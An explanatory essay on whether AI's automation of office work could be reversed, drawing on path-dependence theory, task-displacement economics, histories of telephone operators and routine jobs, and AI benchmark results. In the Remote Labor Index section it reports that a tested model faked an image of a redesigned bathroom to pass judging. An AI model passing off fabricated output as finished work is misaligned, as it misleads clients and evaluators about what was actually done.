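# Can the automation of cognitive work by AI be reversed?

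## What it means to call an economic change irreversible

Cognitive work is paid work that produces information, analysis, judgement or communication, and that people can mostly do on a computer. Examples include bookkeeping, claims handling, legal drafting and programming. Artificial intelligence can now do a growing share of this work, and economists and AI developers disagree about how much of it employers will hand over and how fast. Some of them also claim that the handover could be impossible to undo. If a country automated most of its office work, and ten years later most of its voters and many of its employers regretted it, what would stop the country from going back?

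At first glance, very little seems to prevent the automation of cognitive work from being reversed. People who could do the work would still be there, and an employer who wanted a human accountant could advertise for one. Anyone who thinks the change is irreversible has to explain why hiring people again would not work, or why too few employers would try it.

Labour economists break a job into tasks, which are units of work that an employer can give to a person or a machine. Displacement is the transfer of existing tasks from people to machines. Reinstatement, a term from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is the appearance of new tasks in which people have an advantage, which raises demand for labour again. According to *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical study of firms that replace staff with AI, reinstatement has tended to stabilise the labour market.

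Workers displaced from old tasks have historically fallen back on tasks that machines could not yet do. Tawil (2026) points out in *The AI Labor Debate* that 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. The worry is that AI might learn the new tasks too. Tawil cites Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as willing to bet that new jobs will not fully make up for the lost ones.

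### Four things that might not come back

A change is irreversible when the people who want to undo it cannot do so at an acceptable cost. Writers on AI apply the word to at least four different things, some harder to reverse than others.

Nobody can make the world forget the published methods for building AI. But knowing how to do something doesn't oblige anyone to do it. Countries that ban asbestos, for example, still know how to build with it. The fact that AI cannot be uninvented is therefore not enough to show that offices cannot return to human staff.

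"Irreversible" often describes a firm's choice at current prices. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) has a formal result called "Irreversibility of Automation", which holds human costs and organisational constraints fixed and assumes that switching costs (the one-off costs of moving from human to automated production, or back) are roughly zero. Under those conditions, once an AI agent costs less than an employee after adjusting for risk, a cost-minimising firm never reverts to the employee. This is close to a truism, since such a firm keeps the cheaper option for as long as it stays cheaper. The paper itself lists changes that could bring the employee back, including better human skills, riskier AI and new regulation. A legislature could presumably make firms switch back with a large enough tax.

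Human skill is a harder case because no tax can restore it overnight. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models a population of experts who can take up AI freely but must rebuild their lost skill to give it up. The longer they have relied on AI, the more skill they have to rebuild. A parliament can quickly pass a law requiring a human auditor for every set of accounts, but training those auditors takes longer, and it may take years if the people who used to train them have retired.

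Changes in laws and political power can also make an economic change hard to reverse. Income taxes, pension contributions and the right to strike all depend on a large part of the population earning wages. If that stopped being true, people who wanted to go back might lack the power to force a reversal, regardless of prices and available skills.

An irreversible change is different from one that merely lasts. Farmers replaced horses with tractors and, with few exceptions, never went back, though they could have. Amish farmers still plough with horses. Tractors have lasted because hardly anyone wants to give them up. But the old method also disappears when people want to return to it and cannot. So if offices stayed automated, that alone would not show that the change was irreversible. The evidence would have to come from people who tried to go back to the old way of working.

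### Path dependence

The standard economic account of getting stuck is W. Brian Arthur's model of two technologies that compete for users, published in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur 1989). People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each picks technology A or B and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives railway gauge as an example, since a track width is worth more to a railway if more of the connecting lines use it.

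*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* expresses the payoff from a technology algebraically, as a starting value plus a bonus for every earlier adopter of that technology. In an invented example, people who lean towards technology A value it at 10 and technology B at 8, people who lean towards B value B at 10 and A at 8, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for everybody.

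Suppose six people arrive, three who lean towards A and three who lean towards B. If the three who lean towards A come first, they all take A. The fourth person leans towards B but takes A, because A is now worth 8 + 3 = 11 to them and B is worth only 10. The fifth and sixth also take A, which by then is worth 12 and 13 to them. If the three who lean towards B come first, all six take B. If the two groups alternate, everyone follows their own taste and the market splits evenly. The people and the technologies are the same in all three cases, and only the order of arrival differs. This is called path dependence, which means that where a system ends up depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions.

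With these numbers, once one technology leads by three adoptions, every later arrival chooses it and lengthens the lead. Arthur proved that if people arrive in random order, one technology eventually gets such a lead, but that no one can predict which. Reversing the outcome also becomes more expensive with each further adoption. Winning the next B-leaning person for B would take a subsidy of just over 4 after six adoptions of A, and more than 18 after twenty. For this reason Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the work, held that small taxes and subsidies cannot move a market that has locked in.

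So far neither technology is the better one. Arthur's 1989 article also contained an example in which the market picks the worse, and Margolis and Liebowitz (1997), in *An Overview of Path Dependence*, reprint its payoffs. Here are some of them:

| Earlier adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to each user | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Value of B to each user | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

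The first adopter chooses A because it offers a payoff of 10, while the alternative offers 4. Each later adopter has slightly more reason to choose A than the one before. After a hundred adoptions, each user gets 20 but could have had 34 if everyone had chosen the alternative.

The famous real-world example is the typewriter keyboard, whose history *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes. Around 1870, Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his machine to stop the typebars from jamming. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, but at the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 such machines in the United States. Rivals had better layouts, including the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that are enough to spell over 70 percent of English words. The industry settled on QWERTY in the mid-1890s, even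 though engineers had by then found ways around the jamming problem that it was designed to solve.

David's explanation was touch typing, which came in during the late 1880s and which its teachers built around the Remington layout. Typists learned the layout that employers had, and employers bought the layout that typists knew. Manufacturers could refit their machines more cheaply than typists could retrain, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already used. David called the investment in typing skill "quasi-irreversible". Skills still change more slowly than machines, but with AI this would have the opposite effect. An economy that had stopped teaching a skill would keep using the machines because people would be slow to relearn it.

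*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) describes a loop of this sort inside a single firm. A firm whose staff have little skill in working with AI finds it most profitable to design jobs around automation. Those jobs teach the staff little, so their skill declines further. A firm that starts with skilled staff moves towards augmentation, which means using AI to help workers instead of replacing them. The paper calls the low-skill outcome a trap but names three ways out: heavy investment in education, a subsidy for better job design, or a legal minimum standard. Whether the trap is irreversible then depends on how much these measures would cost.

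### The objection from Liebowitz and Margolis

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the economists who reprinted Arthur's numbers, have spent much of their careers arguing that lock-in to something worse hardly ever happens. They started with the keyboard in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), which found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to the rival layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David had relied on US Navy experiments of the 1940s, in which retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days. Dvorak himself, a lieutenant commander, supervised a Navy study that Liebowitz and Margolis call rigged. They add that if the gain had been real, large firms with many typists would have switched on their own.

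Economists still argue about the case. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, blame David's article for entrenching two misconceptions. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested in laboratory markets whether people would stay with an inferior product and found no instance of it, according to Jane Takes on History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

The details about typewriters rest on a general argument that if everyone is on a bad path, someone can make money by moving them off it. By Arthur's own numbers, this could be cheap. A company that owned technology B could pay each of the first ten adopters a little over 6 to choose B, and each of the next ten a little over 3, for a total of about 90. B would then be worth as much to a newcomer as A would be, and ten adopters later it would be worth more. The gain would be 14 for each of a hundred users.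 Arthur's 1983 paper excludes such moves by assuming that the technologies are open to all, so nobody sets their price, and that adopters do not look ahead. He did expect foresight to make matters worse in some cases, since people may join whatever they think others will join. But markets do sometimes change paths. Sony's Betamax video recorder had a lead of about two years, but VHS machines arrived with longer recording times and were ahead in the United States within months.

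The most useful contribution of the critics Liebowitz and Margolis is their distinction between three degrees of path dependence in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left from childhood on. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly and is costly to change, but nobody could have known that at the time. Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error, in which people knew of a better, feasible path and took the worse one anyway. Only the third degree is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis complain that writers establish the weaker claims and then assert the strongest without establishing it.

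To claim that a country could not reverse the automation of cognitive work, it is enough to show the second degree, in which the country regrets automating but going back would be prohibitively expensive, whether or not anyone was to blame. The claim that governments should act beforehand because firms left to themselves will choose wrongly requires the third degree. The error would have to lie in the original decision to automate, because by Liebowitz and Margolis's accounting a country is right to stay where it is if returning really costs more than it is worth.

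*The AI Layoff Trap* makes a third-degree claim. In its model, workers who lose their jobs stop spending, which hurts every firm, but automating is each firm's best move whatever the others do. Firms therefore automate too much even though they know the result, and no voluntary agreement to hold back would last. This answers the argument about profit, because no private deal can capture the gain from automating less. But it does so only within a model, and Liebowitz and Margolis complain that this literature has many models and very few cases.

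Margolis and Liebowitz also confine their optimism to markets. Gas-guzzling engines can return if people regret giving them up, but they accept that bad arrangements may last a long time where choices are not voluntary transactions, as with governments and slavery. In such cases, those who would gain from a change cannot write an enforceable contract to buy out the people in control. Their objection is therefore strongest against the idea that firms get stuck, and weakest against the idea that lost political power cannot be regained.

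### Hysteresis and one-way doors

A related term, hysteresis, means the persistence of an effect after its cause has gone. For example, a commuter might buy a car because a strike has stopped the trains for a year. When the trains run as before, she keeps driving because she has already paid for the car. The railway would now have to offer better service to win her back than it needed to keep her before the strike.

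Economists have used the idea of irreversibility mostly to explain unemployment that outlasts the recession that caused it. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) applies it to AI. In Battu's model, people who let AI do their searching and experimenting lose the capacity to adapt, and this loss persists after their exposure to AI is reversed. Battu does not think the loss is inevitable, because AI that encourages people to explore has the opposite effect.

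Outside economics, an irreversible decision is usually called a "one-way door". The phrase goes back to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who used it in the company's letter to shareholders for 2015 (Fortune, 2016). Bezos divided decisions into Type 1, which are "irreversible or nearly irreversible" and call for slow deliberation, and Type 2, which a small group can make quickly because it can reverse them. A later Amazon letter defines a one-way door slightly more loosely, as one that is very difficult and perhaps impossible to go back through.

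People who apply the phrase "one-way door" to AI usually want more caution, whereas Bezos used it to argue for less. He thought most decisions were two-way doors and that large companies became slow and timid by treating them all as irreversible, although he conceded in a footnote that companies with the opposite habit tend to fail before they get large. The phrase also assumes a single decision-maker, but many thousands of employers in a country decide separately whether to automate their office work. Each might be able to reverse its own decision by hiring from a pool of trained people that the other employers still maintain, but if they all automate at once, no employer maintains that pool.

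The full claim that AI's automation of cognitive work is irreversible has four linked parts. First, displaced workers cannot fall back on new tasks, because AI takes these over about as fast as they appear. Second, firms do not return to human staff, even when some of them would like to. Third, skills decay, because people neither practise nor study for work that nobody will hire them to do. Fourth, governments and political parties stop depending on people who earn wages.

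A break early in the chain weakens the claim of irreversibility most. If displaced workers can fall back on other work, office automation becomes another case like the tractor. If they can't, but firms can rehire at modest cost, the country has made an expensive mistake that it can correct within a few years. The middle links also reinforce each other, because skills decay only while firms go without human staff, and rehiring costs more as those skills become scarcer.

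## Where displaced workers went in earlier waves of automation

In earlier waves of automation, displaced workers usually had other work to fall back on. If AI leaves them with none, it will break that pattern. Economists have studied the pattern most closely in the United States, where the records are good, and their findings are less comforting than the usual summary that new jobs have always replaced the old ones.

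### A row of tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, model production as a range of tasks, ordered from the smallest human advantage over machines to the largest. Firms use machines for tasks below a cutoff, where machines are cheaper, and hire people for tasks above it. Automation raises the cutoff. New tasks enter at the top of the range, where people have the largest advantage, and the oldest tasks drop out at the bottom.

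In a hypothetical economy with ten tasks and a total income of 100, each task earns 10. Machines do tasks 1 to 4 and people do tasks 5 to 10. Wages come to 60, so the labour share, the part of national income that people earn by working, is 60 percent.

Now a machine takes over task 5. It does the work more cheaply, so the economy produces more, say 105 instead of 100, and each task earns 10.5. People keep five tasks and earn 52.5, which is 12.5 percent less than before, even though the country is 5 percent richer. They would have broken even only if total income had risen to 120. In the model, automation always lowers the labour share, but it lowers total wages only when the productivity gain is too small to make up for the lost task.

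Then someone invents task 11, which people do better than machines, and task 1 becomes obsolete. Machines now do tasks 2 to 5 and people do tasks 6 to 11. The labour share is back at 60 percent, and wages, at 63, are higher than at the start.

In symbols, tasks run from N − 1 to N, machines do everything up to a cutoff I, and the labour share in this simplest version is N − I. Automation raises I and new tasks raise N. In the example, I rose from 0.4 to 0.5 and then N rose from 1 to 1.1. Workers keep their share of income as long as I and N rise at the same rate.

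Acemoglu and Restrepo assume in their model that people have an advantage over machines in new tasks. The model therefore shows what follows if people outperform machines at the next new task, but it can't be used to prove that they will.

### Displacement and reinstatement since 1947

Because nobody records which tasks move from people to machines, Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred these movements from the labour share of each American industry. They subtracted an estimate of how much the share had changed because wages rose or fell relative to the cost of machines. They also separated out the growth of some industries at the expense of others. They attributed the remaining change within each industry to changes in its tasks, counting a fall over a five-year window as displacement and a rise as reinstatement.

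By this measure, displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48 percent a year between 1947 and 1987, and reinstatement raised it by 0.47 percent a year, almost exactly offsetting the loss. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement sped up to 0.70 percent a year while reinstatement slowed to 0.35 percent, a net loss in labour demand of 0.35 percent a year, or about 10 percent over the thirty years. Displacement accelerated most in manufacturing. Productivity also grew more slowly, so there was less new income to make up for the lost tasks.

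These figures are rough estimates, despite being given to two decimal places. An industry that loses tasks to machines and gains as many new ones within the same five years shows no change, so both rates are probably too low. Anything else that cuts the labour share, such as weaker unions or higher profit margins, could also be counted as displacement. Still, the difference between the two periods is large, and the second ended in 2017, so the fallback had weakened well before any company sold a chatbot that could draft a contract.

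### New job titles

A more direct way to identify new kinds of work is to look for new job titles. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) did this with the US Census Bureau's internal index of about 30,000 titles. Americans describe their occupation to the census in their own words, and clerks match each description to the index. When clerks keep seeing a title that fits nothing in the index, their managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add.

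The economists compared editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 to find new job titles, such as "airplane designer" in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. They excluded rewordings of existing titles. For example, they did not count "software applications developer" because the index already had "software developer". The index added some titles late. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 census and "Inventor, aeroplane" in the 1910 census, some forty years before the index listed airplane designers.

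Autor and colleagues estimate that roughly 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers. Tawil cites the 60 percent figure, but a new title is not necessarily a new profession. Waiters, for example, recommended wine long before a title for that work was added in 2010. Many of the new titles describe new expertise within an existing trade, such as an electrician's ability to install solar panels, or a niche that has grown, such as nail care.

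The 60 percent figure is an estimate, because the Census Bureau does not record how many workers hold each title. The economists assumed that if 30 percent of the titles in an occupation were new, 30 percent of its workers held them. They tested this on the full census of 1940. Occupations with a larger share of new titles did have a larger share of workers in them, but the increase was less than proportional, so the estimate may be too high. But the bureau rarely deletes titles that are no longer used, which inflates the number of old titles and pushes the estimate down.

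Between 1940 and 1980, new job titles appeared in much the same kinds of work that people already did, including many middle-wage factory and office jobs. After 1980, new middle-wage jobs became much scarcer. New professional jobs fully offset this decline for college-educated workers, but most of the work that replaced these jobs for workers without a college education was in low-paid personal and health services.

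The study also traced where new job titles come from by comparing the text of US patents since 1920 with job descriptions. The economists classed patents that resemble workers' tasks as automation, such as a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine. They classed patents that resemble what an occupation produces as augmentation, because these make a worker's product better or more varied. One example is a 1999 patent on strengthening and repairing fingernails. New titles appeared in occupations with many augmentation patents, but automation patents did not lead to new titles. Occupations that lost business to Chinese imports gained new titles more slowly.

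These results count against the version of the fallback in which the machine that destroys one job creates the next. On this evidence, the new work came from other inventions and from growing demand, and an economy whose inventors concentrated on automation would get less of it. Autor and colleagues also found that automating patents have cut employment more severely since 1980 than before, while augmenting patents have not raised it any more than before. They are cautious about this finding because their measure of exposure is crude, but it agrees with the slowdown that Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred from entirely different data.

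### What happened to the telephone operators

A country can replace its lost jobs without re-employing the people who lost them, so researchers have to follow individuals to find out whether displaced workers found new work. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) followed American telephone operators.

In 1920, women connected telephone calls by plugging wires into switchboards. It was one of the most common jobs for American women, and the telephone company AT&T was the country's largest employer. Over the next two decades, mechanical switches replaced most local operators in exchanges that served over half of the network, and subscribers got telephones with dials. Smaller cities usually switched all at once, and the timing could be rather arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its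 operators until March 1939. These differences in timing allowed Feigenbaum and Gross to compare 261 smaller cities that switched by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that did not.

After AT&T replaced manual telephone operation with mechanical switching in a city, the number of young women working as operators there fell by 50 to 80 percent. AT&T hired mostly young, white, American-born women, and the change removed about 2 percent of this group's jobs in a city. Because turnover among operators was high, it may have closed off a first job to as many as 10 to 15 percent of the group. Yet the estimated employment rate among later cohorts of these women barely changed, rising by 0.03 percentage points, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out with much confidence a loss as large as the number of operator jobs removed. Women in their early twenties went into typing and secretarial work, which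 paid about as well, while teenagers were more likely to wait tables for lower pay.

Feigenbaum and Gross considered several explanations for this. Wages in the other jobs do not seem to have fallen, though their data could not have detected a change of 10 percent in either direction. They found no sign that young women pushed other groups out. The dial telephone also did not make cities noticeably richer, since telephone rates tended to rise and a business saved less than an hour and a half a year on each telephone. But most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries in that city before. Doctors and lawyers, for instance, may have wanted stenographers all along but lost potential hires to the telephone company. This fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument that new tasks appear because automation makes labour more abundant and cheaper, which leads employers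 to look for new uses for it.

The adjustment depended on the local economy. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, the arrival of dial telephones did lead to lower employment among young women. Young women also fared worse in manufacturing towns, probably because factories there hired mostly men.

The women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross followed them from one census to the next using family trees from a genealogy website, since many had married and changed their names. Operators over 25 whose city switched were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working by the next census than their counterparts elsewhere. Among operators of all ages who still worked, the switch raised the chance that they had moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 percentage points. A 1933 US government report covered 78 operators from two cities a year after they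 lost their jobs. The telephone company had rehired 18 and other industries had hired 33, leaving 27, more than a third, with no recorded new job. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before.

For a thirty-year-old operator in Lawrence, the change was irreversible in the strict sense, because she could not have restored her old work even if she wanted it back. If her younger sister became a typist instead, the sister had no job loss to reverse.

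### After the computer

Typing and secretarial work, which had employed many would-be operators, was among the next to be automated. Autor (2024) describes in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* how computers took over work that follows explicit rules, which economists call routine work and which made up much of clerical and factory employment. People who would once have qualified for it moved into food service, cleaning, security and personal care, which computers could not do but most adults could. The extra competition for these jobs held down their already low wages.

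The share of Americans in routine jobs fell from 40.5 percent in 1979 to 31.2 percent in 2014, according to figures Boing Boing (2017) took from a paper by three economists. *The who and how of disappearing routine jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues, 2014) found that fewer people were entering routine work, while the rate at which people left it had not risen, so mass layoffs were not the main cause. A companion paper, *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (2014), traced most of the decline to changes in the moves young people made. As with the telephone operators, much of the adjustment took place between generations. Routine office workers, who tended to be educated women, often moved to better occupations.

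Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu found in *Disappearing Routine Jobs* that routine work declined most among certain groups, chiefly men with little education and women with an intermediate level of it. These groups also account for a substantial part of the rise in the number of people without work and of the growth in low-paid manual jobs. In the economists' model, advances in automation explained only a small part of these changes, although Boing Boing presented the findings as proof that robots had caused the unemployment. Automation may have contributed to people leaving work altogether, but if the model is right, something else contributed more.

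Keeping a routine job did not protect workers much either. Cortes, in *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs*, reports that men who stayed in one had slower long-run wage growth than men who left, even those who left for less skilled manual work. The men who left may have been more capable to begin with, but the comparison still does not support the idea that displaced workers would have prospered if they had kept their old jobs.

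People who lose a job through no fault of their own usually earn less for years afterwards. Braxton and Taska (*Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, 2023) attribute 45 percent of this drop to technological change. They used online job advertisements to measure how much demand for computer and software skills grew in each occupation between 2007 and 2017. Earnings fell most for workers who lost jobs in the occupations where this demand grew fastest, and the drop came from those who then left the occupation.

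A draughtsman who loses his job after twenty years might find that other firms are still hiring draughtsmen, but want them to know software he has never used. He might then take a lower-paid job that fits his old skills. His trade has new tasks, but other people get them. Retraining might close part of this gap, and Braxton and Taska suggest that governments could include it in their support for the unemployed.

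A technology can benefit an occupation overall but hurt some of its workers. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, matched patents to the earnings records of individual American workers. Inventions that complemented an occupation were associated with more jobs and a larger total wage bill in it, but also with slower earnings growth for its older and better-paid workers, presumably because employers had been paying them for their mastery of the old methods. AI could therefore create more jobs for accountants, for example, while slowing earnings growth for older accountants.

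### Whether demand for cognitive work peaked in 2000

The evidence so far suggests that displaced workers did best when they moved into professional work. In *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016) argue that demand for cognitive tasks had already begun to fall around 2000, when the boom in technology companies collapsed. Highly skilled workers then moved down the occupational ladder and took jobs that less educated people used to do. In the working-paper version, they add that less educated workers moved further down in turn, and that some left the labour force.

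Here, displaced workers took jobs from other people. Feigenbaum and Gross looked for this effect among young women who might have become telephone operators and did not find it. The difference matters a great deal for AI, because lawyers and programmers who lose their work would be well placed to outcompete others for the remaining jobs.

Beaudry and colleagues explain the reversal with a model in which cognitive work builds a stock of lasting assets. For example, a company might want a hundred computer systems and have its staff build twenty a year for five years. If each system lasts twenty years, the company then needs to build only five replacements a year, which takes a quarter of the staff. Demand for cognitive workers falls even though their work has not been automated.

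If this explanation is right, the reversal is not evidence that computers had started to replace professionals. Hiring during the early years of a new technology would also be a poor guide to what comes later, and that would include companies' advertisements for people to install AI.

There are reasons to doubt that the decline was lasting. The year 2000 was the peak of a boom, so much of what followed may look like a decline only because it is measured from there. Autor describes graduates' earnings as rising steeply as computers spread, and *New Frontiers* finds that new work for the college-educated shifted towards the professions between 1980 and 2018. But neither treats the years after 2000 separately, so a long rise followed by a stall would also fit their findings. The claimed move of skilled workers into lower-skilled jobs after 2000 could also have happened because the number of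 graduates grew faster than the number of good jobs, without an absolute fall in demand for cognitive work. The reversal suggests that professional work does not grow without limit, but it is weaker evidence than the findings on people who lost their jobs.

### How long it took

The oldest case, that of Britain's handloom weavers, is also the worst. Autor recounts that factories quickly displaced them after 1815, and although the new industries were far more productive, working-class living standards did not begin to rise for five decades. By then, a weaver who had lost his trade at thirty would have been eighty. The jobs that eventually built a middle class, such as electrician, machinist and telephone operator, mostly went to people who had never been handloom weavers.

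Telephone operators had the advantage that AT&T automated slowly. Inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but the company began to automate only in the late 1910s and took until late in the twentieth century to finish, a delay that Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) examine in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. Cities therefore switched one at a time, so displaced operators could move elsewhere, and operators in cities that had switched were more likely to do so. Feigenbaum and Gross expect most automation today to spread over longer periods than a single city's switch to dial, which would give young people time to choose other careers. Whether they will have that time with AI depends on how fast employers adopt it, and office workers cannot move to a town that the software has not reached.

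Other work did become available after earlier waves of automation, but it often took decades and often did not reach the people who had lost their jobs. Since 1980, the better-paid new work has been mostly professional and has relied on analysis and judgement that computers could not supply.

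## Why AI might also take the new tasks

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, workers keep their share of income only if new tasks that people do better than machines appear as fast as machines take over old ones. In the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that they won't. He thinks workers recovered from earlier shocks because each machine could do only a small part of what people can do. A farmhand replaced by a threshing machine could take a factory job running a loom, which the threshing machine could not do.

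Amodei expects AI to be different partly because it is improving so fast. In about two years, AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing nearly all the code of some engineers at his company. He concedes that speed alone would make the change painful but not permanent. His stronger argument is that AI can learn many kinds of work at once. Someone who lost a junior job in finance could once have moved into consulting or law, which call for similar general abilities, but AI is learning all three at the same time. He expects it to be good at any new jobs too, so he calls it "a general labor substitute for humans". He also doesn't expect people to be able to rely on the tasks AI does badly, because developers collect examples of each failure and train the next model on them. Amodei sells the technology he describes, which gives him inside knowledge and a reason to rate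 it highly.

*The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (February 2026), by the investment research firm CitriniResearch, presents the same idea as a fictional memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent. New jobs such as prompt engineer appear, but dozens of old jobs disappear for each new one, and the new ones pay much less. Displaced programmers cannot move into managing AI, because AI already does that too. A product manager who once earned $180,000 now earns $45,000 driving for Uber, until self-driving cars threaten that job as well. Layoffs also reduce spending, which leads to more layoffs. CitriniResearch calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction", so it illustrates how this could happen but is not evidence that it will.

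The economist Wassily Leontief made an older version of the argument in the early 1980s, when he compared workers to farm horses. Horses had plenty of work for most of the industrial age, since goods still had to get to and from the railway station. Once engines could plough and haul, there was no new work for horses, because they had little to offer except strength. People can do much more, so the comparison holds only if AI comes to match human abilities as completely as engines matched those of horses, which is the point in dispute.

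### How long a new task lasts

The fallback fails only if new work is mostly cognitive, AI learns it soon after it appears, and physical work cannot absorb everyone else at similar pay.

Going by the census job titles that Autor and colleagues studied, well-paid new work is cognitive, but not all new work is, since the new titles also covered nail care and the installation of solar panels.

How soon AI learns new work matters more than it might seem. The amount of labour employed in new tasks at any moment equals the amount that enters them each year multiplied by the number of years they last. Suppose new tasks take in 0.5 percent of a country's labour each year. If people keep each task for 40 years before a machine takes it over, new tasks sustain 0.5 × 40 = 20 percent of employment. If people keep each task for four years, new tasks sustain 2 percent. Inventors and employers create new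 work at exactly the same pace in both cases. (The figure of 0.5 percent is invented but not outlandish. If 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in titles added since 1940, that is a little under 0.8 percent a year.)

If new tasks lasted four years instead of 40, the economy would have to create them ten times as fast to keep 20 percent of workers in them. Someone who spent a 40-year career in four-year tasks would have to learn ten of them.

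But new tasks would sustain much more employment if a few of them were durable. If nine new tasks in ten last four years and the tenth lasts 40, the average is 7.6 years and new tasks sustain 3.8 percent of employment, more than half of it in the tasks that last 40 years. Slow adoption also helps, because a task lasts until an employer automates it, which may be years after a machine could first do it. Amodei accepts that some firms will take years to adopt AI, but he thinks this only delays the effects.

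*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives one reason to expect that AI would soon take over new tasks too. It breaks jobs down into units far smaller than the tasks in an official job description, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's expression. Korinek and Suh argue that innovation only recombines these units and doesn't create new ones. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. People did all of those things long before there was AI to prompt. If AI could already do every unit, it could do a new task as soon as the task appeared.

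The weak point in this argument is the assumption that software that can do each part of a job can do the whole job. It may still fail to put the parts together or to notice that the result is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving AI whole jobs.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, most of them bought from the professionals who had done them. The projects included architectural plans, product designs, animations and data analysis. Half had taken a person more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. Each agent got the client's written brief and files. Human judges then compared the agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

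In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Some failures were crude, such as a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. By mid-2026 the top score was 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the top score in November 2026 was 41.3 percent, achieved by the model the paper introduces. That model's immediate predecessor scored 17.9 percent.

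Better models explain only part of the rise. By mid-2026 the testers were also giving each agent up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised its work and sent it back for revision. Employers can buy these things too, so the whole rise is relevant when predicting whether people or AI will get the work.

The Center for AI Safety also found that projects that took people longer were no harder for AI. Agents finished some work in minutes that would have taken a person hours, and failed at some that a professional does quickly, such as writing down a piece of music by ear. So people will not keep a task just because it takes them a long time.

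A score of 41.3 percent does not mean that AI can replace 41.3 percent of remote workers, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve dealing with the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that depend on a team, such as project management. Replacement also depends on price. The testers let one model, Fable 5, spend up to $150 on each project. If it had always spent the full amount, each success would have cost about $950, 50 percent more than the average human price. It often spent less, and at a success rate of 41.3 percent the same budget would come to about $360 per success. Someone also has to check which projects succeeded. When the testers tried an AI judge, it passed 17.9 percent of one model's work, while human judges passed 6.3 percent. That model had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, which judges could only discover by opening the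 3D file.

The index also measures old tasks. It shows that AI is quickly catching up with work that freelancers have done for years, but the argument about the fallback depends on work that does not exist yet. Mazeika and colleagues address this by comparing AI with the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do their next jobs, because it had no general abilities. They think an AI that could do all of today's remote work, without having been trained for those particular projects, would probably be able to do tomorrow's as well. This seems right for an AI that scores close to 100 percent. It is less clear for one that scores 41 percent, because new work seldom arrives with a complete written brief, as every project in the index did.

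So far, at least some new work is going to people. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients were combining skills in new ways and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work than others. We would expect these findings in the early years of reinstatement, but also if people did the new tasks for only four years before AI took them over. The study is too recent to show which is happening.

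### Whether physical work could take everyone in

Office workers could still move into manual work, as many would-be clerks did after computers took over routine office jobs. In CitriniResearch's scenario, so many office workers move into service and gig work that they push down pay for the people already doing it.

How far pay would fall depends on how much customers spend on physical work. In a country with 50 cognitive workers and 50 physical ones, ten of the cognitive workers might lose their jobs and switch to physical work. If customers spend the same total on physical work as before, 60 people share what 50 used to earn, and pay falls by a sixth. If cheap AI makes customers richer and they spend a fifth more on builders, nurses and cooks, pay does not fall. The newcomers would probably still earn less than they used to, because they would be beginners in their new jobs.

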